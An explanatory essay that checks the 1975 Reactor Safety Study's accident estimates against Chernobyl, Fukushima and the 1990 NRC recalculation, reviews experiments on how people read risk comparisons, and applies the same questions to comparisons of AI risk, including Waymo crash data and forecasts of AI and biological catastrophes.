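On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its emergency generators started, but a tsunami then disabled most of them, and the cores of three reactors melted. Analysts who pooled reactors from different countries now had several core melts to count.

In 2012, Johannes Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four reactor meltdowns, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. They divided these by 14,500 reactor-years to get one meltdown per 3,625 reactor-years, then rounded this to a lower frequency of one per 5,000. In 2016, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting reached a similar figure of one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, depending on which database they used.

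Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette instead counted accidents that cost at least $20 million. They found that the rate of such accidents had dropped significantly after Chernobyl, but that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events. Before allowing for improvements made after 2011, their models gave an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

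How accurate the 1975 estimate looks can depend on what is counted. The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies one core melt in that time.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many at the study's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima, as two accidents | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| The same, with Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
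| Chernobyl and each Fukushima reactor | 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| The same, with Three Mile Island | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The last two chances are too low, because the formula treats the failures of the three Fukushima reactors as independent, and one tsunami disabled them all. Counting accidents instead of reactors avoids this mistake, but it counts a disaster at a six-reactor plant the same as one at a single-reactor plant. The table also leaves out earlier cases of melted fuel at reactors of types the 1975 study didn't cover, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

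The same objection applies to Chernobyl. Its reactor used graphite to sustain fission, became more powerful as its cooling water boiled, and had no containment building like those at Surry or Peach Bottom, so the accident is weak evidence of the chance of one at an American plant. Fukushima is more relevant because its reactors were boiling water reactors of General Electric design, with the same general type of containment as Peach Bottom. American plants mostly face smaller tsunamis, but they can lose all their power in other ways.

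Nearly every accident involved some feature that other plants lack, so excluding all the unusual ones would leave almost nothing to count. Pooling them gives a useful average for the world's past reactors, but not the risk at a particular plant today. The pooled rate is two to five times the study's, depending on the count, a difference too small to change how reactors compare with hurricanes and fires.

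### Deaths, land and cost at Chernobyl and Fukushima

The study's largest estimates of harm from one reactor are for accidents with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Compared with those estimates, the two worst accidents on record caused far fewer short-term deaths but affected more land and cost more.

| Harm | Largest value in the 1975 study | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
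| Early deaths from radiation | 3,300 | 28 workers and firefighters | none |
| Latent cancer deaths | about 45,000 over 30 years | 4,000 to 16,000 in estimates by UN bodies | probably too few to detect |
| Land people had to leave | 290 square miles | over 1,500 square miles | about 440 square miles in 2013 |
| Damage outside the plant | $14 billion, or about $60 billion in 2016 prices | disputed | about $120 billion |

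The study counts early deaths only among people living nearby, and its charts of deaths start at ten, so neither accident would appear on them. That fits the study's finding that few core melts would kill many people within a year. In both places, most residents left before receiving a lethal dose.

Estimates of Chernobyl's cancer deaths differ mainly in whom they include. The estimate of 4,000 covers about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people, while the estimate of 16,000 covers all of Europe, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Some critics have published higher totals. Even 4,000 is over a hundred times the number of early radiation deaths, so a chart limited to early deaths would miss nearly all the people the accident killed.

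The charts' definition of a death would also have missed deaths caused by the evacuation at Fukushima. Local authorities have attributed more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships after the disaster, many of them among old or sick people who had to leave hospitals and nursing homes. The earthquake and tsunami contributed, so the reactors can't be blamed for all of these deaths. But evacuation clearly killed far more people there than radiation did, and the 1975 team counted evacuation only as a way to save lives.

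In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, and it has since raised the estimate to 23.4 trillion. About 8 trillion of the 2016 total was for dismantling the plant, which the study's figure does not include. The remaining 13.5 trillion yen was worth about $120 billion, twice the study's inflation-adjusted maximum. But three reactors melted, so the cost per reactor was about $40 billion, which is within the study's range.

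Differences between the sites also make it hard to say how wrong the study was. Most of Fukushima's radioactivity blew over the Pacific, which reduced the damage, and the Japanese government set its own limits for when residents had to leave. Land prices and compensation rules differ too. The figures still show that an accident with no early radiation deaths can do more property damage than the study's worst case, which included 3,300 such deaths.

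Costs at Chernobyl are even less certain. Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a 1990 newspaper report that the accident cost the Soviet Union over three times the economic benefit of all its other nuclear plants. Soviet prices make that comparison hard to check. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, but nearly all of that was inside the plant, so the accident would barely show on the study's chart of property damage.

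### The 1990 recalculation of Surry and Peach Bottom

The NRC repeated the whole analysis for five plants, including the two studied in 1975, and published it in December 1990 as *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). Rasmussen and the other members of the panel that reviewed a late draft compared its results with those from 1975, but only for accidents that start with failures inside the plant.

| | Surry, 1975 | Surry, 1990 | Peach Bottom, 1975 | Peach Bottom, 1990 |
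|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of core damage per year | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 530,000 |
| Upper bound divided by median | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Containment stays intact after core damage | never | 82% | never | 26% |

Part of the fall came from changes to the plants. Surry's owners had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors, so that either could supply the other. This more than made up for the newly discovered danger that the seals on the main cooling pumps might fail, which made small leaks ten times as likely. At Peach Bottom, operators could now vent the containment to relieve pressure. Better calculations also showed that the reactor would produce less power than the 1975 team had thought if its control rods failed to enter the core. Because the plants had changed, the lower figures don't prove that the original estimates were too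 high in 1975.

NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of the 1990 report, also compares the two studies' estimates of radioactive releases. For early containment failures, which matter most for deaths, the 1975 estimates were near the upper end of the 1990 range. For late failures, the 1990 estimates were somewhat higher, partly because the 1975 team did not know that iodine could escape long after the core melted.

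An accident must release roughly 10 percent of a reactor's iodine to cause early deaths. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated about 13 such releases per million reactor-years at Surry and 27 at Peach Bottom. The 1990 averages for the five plants ranged from one to five. The 1990 estimate for Surry averaged about two early deaths per million reactor-years, compared with the 1975 estimate of 30 for an average plant. This reduction would lower the nuclear line on the 1975 charts by about a factor of ten.

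Latent deaths hardly fell, if at all. The 1990 average for Surry was roughly 0.005 latent deaths a year, about 2,500 for every early death. A hundred such plants would cause about half a latent death a year, the minimum implied by the 1975 summary. Leaving out latent cancers would therefore distort a chart drawn from the 1990 results even more than it distorted the original.

### How the 1990 report drew its uncertainty

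As in 1975, the analysts gave each uncertain input a range of values and had a computer draw from the ranges repeatedly. This time they used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equally likely slices and draws from every slice, so a modest number of runs covers the whole range.

Seven panels of three to ten experts supplied ranges for the most important inputs that had little data behind them. The experts received training on overconfidence and practiced on almanac questions with known answers. After discussing their methods, they gave their probabilities in private to avoid pressure to conform. The analysts weighted their answers equally. The NRC called the resulting distributions subjective because many of the inputs were judgments.

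This was far more open than the square-root method of 1975, but the review panel pointed out that one high estimate can dominate an average. If four experts put a probability at one in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000, the average is 2.8 in 10,000, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for over 70 percent of it.

The 1990 report's bounds on core damage were about as wide as those from 1975, which the Lewis group had called greatly understated. Both sets probably cover only the uncertainties their analysts included, so the similar widths do little to vindicate the old bounds, even though the later methods were better. The 1990 report left out sabotage, accidents during shutdown and mistaken actions such as those at Three Mile Island. It also did not carry the uncertainties in weather, health effects and evacuation through to the final risk. The NRC advised caution with any core-damage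 frequency below one in 100,000, and the new median for Peach Bottom is far below that.

A risk study that leaves out fires and earthquakes can miss much of the risk. At Peach Bottom, the average estimate for fires was about 20 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, over four times the figure for failures inside the plant's own systems. The estimate for earthquakes was 77 per million using one group's hazard estimates and 3 per million using another's.

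Lochbaum found similar disagreements in the risk studies that plant owners prepared in the 1990s. The calculated chance of an accident at Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner, at first differed by a factor of 13, then by a factor of 2 after recalculation. Lochbaum argued that such studies also assumed perfect compliance with safety rules and no design errors, although owners reported many violations and design errors each year. Some of those problems are surely too minor to affect the risk, but a change from 13 to 2 through recalculation suggests that error factors of 5 or 6 are still too small.

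### Later estimates of the harm from a release

Since 1975, some studies have estimated worse consequences than the Reactor Safety Study did, and others have estimated milder ones. A study of reactor sites, whose calculations a House subcommittee released in 1982, assumed a very large release at each actual site. Lochbaum cites the calculations to claim that a reactor accident could kill more people than the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki. That would be many times the 3,300 early deaths in the 1975 worst case. The claim concerns the harm if such a release happens, not how likely one is.

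More recent work has concentrated on accidents that analysts consider realistic. In *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, Mattie, Bixler and colleagues (2014) simulated an accident in which Peach Bottom lost all its alternating current for a long time and nobody managed to restore cooling. They ran the simulation 865 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 87 percent of the runs, the risk of an early death was zero at every distance. Some risk of early death extended as far as ten miles in only three runs.

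These results agree with Fukushima, where similar reactors lost power and nobody died early from radiation. But they assume that 99.5 percent of people in the emergency zone evacuate. Mattie and colleagues also left out the probability of the blackout, so their results can't be placed on the 1975 chart without a separate estimate of frequency. Their analysis covers only one way Peach Bottom's core might melt and doesn't include any uncertainty from the accidents it leaves out.

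### The rarest accidents

The study put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year. The world's reactors have run for 20,000 reactor-years without one, which sets an upper limit on that chance of 3/20,000, or one in 6,700. This limit is 15,000 times the study's figure. Lowering it to that figure would take 300 million reactor-years without such an accident, or nearly 700,000 years with about 440 reactors.

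The five reactor meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are a weak check on the study's estimate that one core melt in 150 would kill at least ten members of the public through radiation within a year. None of the five did. Even if they were independent, this would show only that fewer than about 45 percent of melts are that deadly. If the true share were one in ten, there would still be a 59 percent chance of seeing none in five.

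Engineers can test parts of the calculation separately, for example by measuring the pressure at which a model containment breaks or by checking weather records. But to multiply the parts, they also need to know how the parts depend on one another. At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami that left the reactors without power also damaged roads and disabled most of the radiation monitors around the plant, just when officials had to decide whom to evacuate.

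## Experiments on how people read risk comparisons

Rasmussen's team defended the comparison charts by arguing that people need something to compare very rare disasters with. Psychologists have since tested this idea. A comparison can give people a more accurate sense of how large a risk is, or it can persuade them to accept the risk. The experiments support the first effect somewhat better than the second, though few measured accuracy directly.

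### Few expected deaths, but the highest perceived risk

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people in Oregon to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Their first participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. In a study published in 1979, they compared 40 League members and 30 college students with 15 professional risk assessors. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it 20th.

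Yet the League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused between 20 and 30 American deaths in an average year, fewer than any other item. For an especially disastrous year, they multiplied the figure by about a hundred, far more than for anything else. A table of average yearly deaths, like the one in the Executive Summary, would have done little to change their minds, because they already thought the average was low.

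Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported in *Facts vs. Fears* that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, far more than in the Reactor Safety Study's worst case. According to *Images of disaster*, most of the data on these opponents came from surveys at the University of Oregon and of League members in Eugene, so the data may not represent the wider public.

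Participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, combined with the estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk judgments almost perfectly. The experts' judgments were not related to any of the nine qualities. Few people dreaded diagnostic X-rays, although these expose people to radiation, as nuclear power can. Slovic and his colleagues suggested that people might dread nuclear power more because they associate it with nuclear weapons.

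Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The 33 who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, second only to handguns at 77, and the order of all 30 items was much the same as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83). All 75 people rated the nine qualities on scales from 1 to 7.

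| | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 34 | 50 | 20 |
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Controllable (7 = most) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Old and familiar (7 = most) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Kills many at once (7 = most) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded (7 = most) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
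| Likely to be fatal (7 = most) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

On average, participants rated nuclear power the most involuntary, dreaded and likely to be fatal of the 30 items, and the least controllable and familiar. They considered commercial aviation, which also appears on the 1975 chart, just as likely to kill many people at once and almost as likely to be fatal, but rated its risk at about half that of nuclear power. They also considered flying much more voluntary and familiar. A chart of deaths and frequencies leaves out both of these qualities, though one pair of hazards can't show which of them mattered.

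A correlation between dread and perceived risk can't show that dread causes people to rate a risk highly, since people may dread whatever they already think is dangerous. An experiment described in Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* gives better evidence of cause. People supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology the numbers described.

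Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable. The participants who had judged risk wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer, but they were nearly satisfied with handguns, the item they considered riskiest. In 1978 people had mostly wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in 2013 this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The change may not mean much with so few participants, but the handgun ratings show that people can consider a risk very large and still accept it.

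### The 1988 ranking of comparisons

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, published *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman 1988), a manual to help plant managers explain air pollution to their neighbors. It sorts 14 types of risk comparison into five ranks, from most to least acceptable. The comparisons made in the nuclear debate can be sorted the same way.

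| Rank | Types of comparison | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a safety standard, or another estimate of the same risk | The 1975 and 1990 estimates for Surry |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, other solutions to the same problem, or the same risk elsewhere | Nuclear and coal plants with equal output |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm and all its sources | 170 extra cancers a year beside 17,000 from other causes |
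| 4 | Costs, benefits, workers' risks, other risks from the same source, or other causes of the same disease | Cancers from a reactor accident and from radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Reactors beside hurricanes and meteors |

The ranking came from the writers' experience rather than from experiments. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the part of the manual that sets out the ranking, argues that people resent a comparison when the speaker seems to have already decided what risk they should accept. If a manager tells a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than driving to the meeting, the audience may take this to mean that anyone who drives has lost the right to object to the plant. Lewis and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the soothing tone of the Executive Summary.

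The writers also warned managers that the data behind comparisons were often poor, and one of their own examples has this problem. In an imaginary town of 3,500 people, a plant's emissions of ethylene oxide, a chemical used to sterilize surgical instruments, cause 0.007 extra cancers a year. Most of the sample statements treat this number as the total over 70 years, which would give each resident a lifetime risk of two in a million. One statement puts the risk of death from lightning at least 140 times higher. But at the Reactor Safety Study's figure of one in two million a year, lightning would kill about 35 people in a million over 70 years, which is only 17 times as many. If the 0.007 cancers are counted per year, as in the scenario, the plant would be four times as dangerous as lightning.

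### Testing the ranking

For *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four diverse groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements, one of each type. Participants imagined that the plant manager was a friend in another town who wanted advice on a talk to residents. They rated the statements on seven measures, including clarity, reassurance and whether the statement would build trust. Their ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and they rated the comparison with unrelated risks fairly highly.

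Two of the manual's three writers, Slovic and Covello, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They called the results surprising but argued that advising a friend is very different from sitting in an angry meeting. They also pointed out that the statement about unrelated risks included a disclaimer saying its only purpose was to put the size of the risk in context. Most such comparisons have no disclaimer, and people often use them to argue that a risk is acceptable.

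Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, tested both objections. *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (Johnson 2003) describes the first experiment, in which over 200 residents read either the original scenario or one about a local dispute with a manager they did not know. Neither version produced ratings that matched the 1988 ranking. The residents also differed so much that no single ranking would have suited most of them.

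In the second experiment, reported in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) added a sentence to some of the comparisons saying that the factory's risks "should be acceptable to you." The 303 participants rated these comparisons no worse than the others, and they were just as likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them when the sentence was missing. So leaving out any claim about acceptability, as Rasmussen's team said it had, doesn't ensure that readers will see a comparison as neutral. But every type of comparison got a positive average rating, so seeing an attempt to persuade did not make most participants dislike the comparisons.

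Although the comparisons were about risk, they raised participants' estimates of the factory's benefits and did not significantly lower their estimates of its risk. This may be because people form a general impression of the factory, and a reassuring number improves it.

### The asbestos trial

Slovic, Kraus and Covello also ran their own experiment, recruiting 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a company whose asbestos insulation was in a school. All the jurors read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. A second group also saw a table comparing this with 88,000 deaths per million from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet soda and 11 from eating peanut butter, along with reassuring testimony from the company's expert. A third group also read an opposing expert's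 criticism that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, especially on behalf of children who have no choice.

| Information | Jurors | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Estimate and comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Estimate, comparisons and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison had a large effect, and the criticism removed all of it. But the groups were small, so a rough 95 percent interval for the 24-point difference in guilty verdicts between the first two groups runs from about zero to 49 points.

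After giving their verdicts, jurors in the first group saw the comparisons too. Twenty-one of the 30 lowered their rating of the risk and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. The table changed how large the risk seemed to these jurors, but had much less effect on whether they thought the company had done wrong. They may have kept their verdicts partly to stay consistent.

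Johnson repeated the trial in New Jersey (*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, 2002) and found the same pattern, but with much smaller effects. When the company's expert raised the likely criticisms first and dismissed them, the opposing testimony had less influence. This technique could help an honest expert explain a comparison's limits, but it would work equally well for someone defending a misleading comparison.

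People's existing beliefs affected their reactions far more than the comparison did. In a further version with 309 people, Johnson (2004), in *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, found that concern about asbestos and general beliefs about risk, such as whether any exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer, explained 33 percent of the variation in reactions. Adding age, income, other personal details and every feature of the comparisons raised this only to 36 percent. People did react more negatively when a comparison covered several kinds of harm, such as injuries and illnesses as well as deaths. A more complete chart that included cancers and abandoned land might therefore have made reactors look worse to readers.

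### Paper questionnaires and public meetings

These experiments mostly measured what people wrote about an invented case a few minutes after reading about it. Participants who called a comparison clear might still have misunderstood the risk. A positive rating doesn't show how someone would vote on a real plant or whether they would move away from one. Many of Johnson's participants were volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher organizations, and they read each message once, whereas Americans heard the meteor comparison repeatedly for years.

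Reactions may also depend on the setting. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), a summary of the whole project, reports that 22 people in two focus groups disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving, although questionnaire respondents rated such comparisons positively. The focus groups wanted to compare like with like, such as different ways of generating energy. In a later note introducing the manual by Covello and colleagues, Sandman conceded that research had not confirmed all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions," but he still defended its advice about the worst comparisons, especially for angry audiences. The experiments don't rule out his view, because none of them had a manager address an angry crowd.

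People most welcomed comparisons they could use in their own decisions. In experiments with customers of two water utilities, Johnson found that people had a higher opinion of their tap water after seeing how it compared with other utilities' water. But they were no less concerned about its safety and did not change their plans to buy bottled water.

### Familiar numbers, logarithmic scales and error ranges

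The familiar number in a comparison can distort people's estimates. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, some participants learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated the deaths from 40 causes. Those given the smaller number made lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five. A chart with many hazards should reduce this problem, since no single number sets the scale. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* similarly favors using several comparisons, in case readers badly misjudge one of them.

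People also underestimate what a diagram leaves out. Slovic and his colleagues showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. When they removed three of the six main branches, the share of failures that students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 8 percent to 47 percent, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. Readers of the 1975 charts would probably also have underestimated the cancers the charts left out, even if they had noticed the footnote.

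A more basic problem is that people can misread logarithmic axes. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84 percent answered correctly when the scale was linear, but only 41 percent did when it was logarithmic. The Reactor Safety Study's charts are probably even harder to read, because both of their axes are logarithmic.

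Showing a range of estimates seems to harm trust less than officials might fear. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range made people see a figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. However, most of the figures were about everyday subjects such as unemployment, where the ranges were far narrower than a realistic range for reactor accidents.

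Johnson and Slovic (1994) studied ranges for health risks in three experiments, using mock news stories with between 180 and 272 people each. In their 1995 journal article, they reported that people could recognize uncertainty when the story presented it simply. Some participants took an agency's range as a sign of honesty, and others as a sign of incompetence. The Executive Summary had given a risk of one in five billion, and people in these experiments found even one in a million less believable than one in a thousand.

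## Comparisons of AI risks with familiar hazards

Like the 1975 charts, comparisons of AI with familiar hazards rest on mixed evidence. Some use recorded events, such as the crashes that robotaxi companies count. Estimates of extinction risk have no such record to draw on, so they rely on expert judgment or on models that combine judgment with available data. The nuclear debate suggests four questions to ask of any such comparison: where the number comes from, how wide its bounds are, whether the comparison counts the same harm over the same exposure for both hazards, and whether anyone treats a small number as proof that a risk is acceptable.

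### Waymo's count of crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and compares their crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023 over that distance.

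The human rate comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's taxis drive most. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

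Both the Waymo and human crash rates include any crash that injures someone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. Both count the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers' crashes would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a smaller reduction, from 4.06 crashes per million miles to 1.28. The difference may come partly from which crashes and miles each analysis included.

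Waymo publishes 95 percent confidence intervals, which matter more for severe crashes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. For a count of three, the Poisson formulas that Rasmussen's team used for hurricanes give a range of 0.8 to 7.8. Even the top of that range is about 87 percent below the human figure.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3/271 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate.

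The record is even weaker evidence about a disaster involving many cars. A faulty software update could reach the whole fleet and cause hundreds of crashes on one day, a common cause failure that years of separate crashes would not predict. The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software, just as the hurricane curve combined storms from before and after modern forecasting. Waymo relies on separate tests to decide whether a new version is safe.

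A rate per mile also can't show whether total injuries will fall. Waymo argues that crashes would increase only if its service raised total driving by more than 80 percent, but this doesn't follow from the rates. A robotaxi trip that replaces a human-driven one would have to be more than five times as long to cause as many injuries, but one that replaces a train ride may add risk no matter how short it is.

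Waymo denies that the comparison with human drivers shows its cars are safe enough, and leaves that decision to a separate safety review. But it also cites a RAND Corporation study to argue against waiting for perfect technology. Waymo's use of a comparison is fairer than the one in the 1975 summary, because robotaxis and human drivers provide the same service.

### AI beside pandemics, nuclear war and airplanes

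In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war."

The statement contains no numbers, so it has no bounds to check. It compares how much attention the dangers deserve, not how likely they are, and someone could sign it while believing that nuclear war is a hundred times more likely than an AI catastrophe. Pandemics have killed millions many times without threatening humanity's survival, whereas AI appears in the statement only as a cause of extinction. Listing AI with pandemics and nuclear war may still lead readers to assume that the three are about equally likely.

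In March 2023 Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a numerical comparison with air travel in The New York Times, asking readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half of its engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 percent. The figure was the median answer to one question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. About one in six of the researchers contacted responded, and only some of them were asked that question. People worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

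Taken literally, 10 percent is 1.4 million times the risk of boarding a flight, which was one in 13.7 million worldwide in 2018–2022. But a flight lasts a few hours, and the survey question had no deadline. If the 10 percent is spread evenly over a century, the risk is about one in 950 a year. Someone who takes 20 flights a year has a yearly risk of one in 685,000, which makes the first risk about 700 times the second. The century is an arbitrary choice, but comparing the two risks requires choosing some period.

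The remaining gap is large, but it compares a count of deaths with a set of opinions. Aircraft engineers have test results and failure records for nearly every part of a plane. Asking whether to board also means judging whether a risk is acceptable from its size alone. The point about consent is fair, since most people have no say in whether companies build advanced AI, but it would hold equally if the figure were 1 percent.

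### Forecasts that reverse the ranking

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that covered several of these dangers. In 2022, specialists and "superforecasters," generalists with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance of catastrophes that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives their median answers.

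| Catastrophe by | AI, according to AI specialists | AI, according to superforecasters | Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.50% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 4% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. With the AI specialists' estimate of AI risk in place of theirs, an AI catastrophe becomes three times as likely as a nuclear one. The ranking also reverses for 2050, but not for 2030. The comparison uses the same harm and the same period for both hazards, so the ranking depends only on whose estimate of AI risk one accepts.

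Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The estimates cannot be checked against accident records, because nobody has seen an event of either kind. They also date from 2022, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

The way a question is asked can affect risk estimates more than the choice of experts. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when respondents were asked for odds and given different examples. Comparisons with familiar hazards, which are meant to explain an estimate, may therefore change it.

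A median also doesn't show how much a group disagrees. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. Nugent and colleagues give a rate of 0.009 percent a year for impacts by asteroids wider than 140 meters. At the median, the outbreak is 33 times as likely as such an impact, but at the lower end of the middle half it is only about half as likely.

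### Alarm and reassurance from the same research

Those outbreak estimates can support different headlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 people was also 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

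In Parry and colleagues' second survey, by contrast, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after seeing the results of a trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to AI and the internet, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the group with AI to complete them.

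A campaigner could accurately report that experts think AI raises the risk fivefold, and a company could accurately report that a trial led forecasters to lower their estimate by a third. The results don't contradict each other, because answering a virologist's questions is different from working with living cells. The trial is also less reassuring than it sounds, because there were about four successes in one group and five in the other, and four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent. It tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

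In the survey, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Somewhat reassuringly, their estimate fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Quoting either figure without its conditions would mislead people.

The comparison with meteors has also been used to reassure people about AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01 percent and called it less likely than an asteroid doing so. But after the asteroid surveys, the remaining chance that an asteroid over a kilometer wide will hit the Earth is only about 0.001 percent per century, and few of those impacts would kill everyone. So even if LeCun's bound of 0.01 percent is correct, it is too high to show that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity over the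 coming century.

### Limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft

Some proposals for AI borrow a risk limit from another industry instead of comparing risks. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The goal, which works out to about one early death per two million people a year, made a comparison with familiar hazards into an official standard. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

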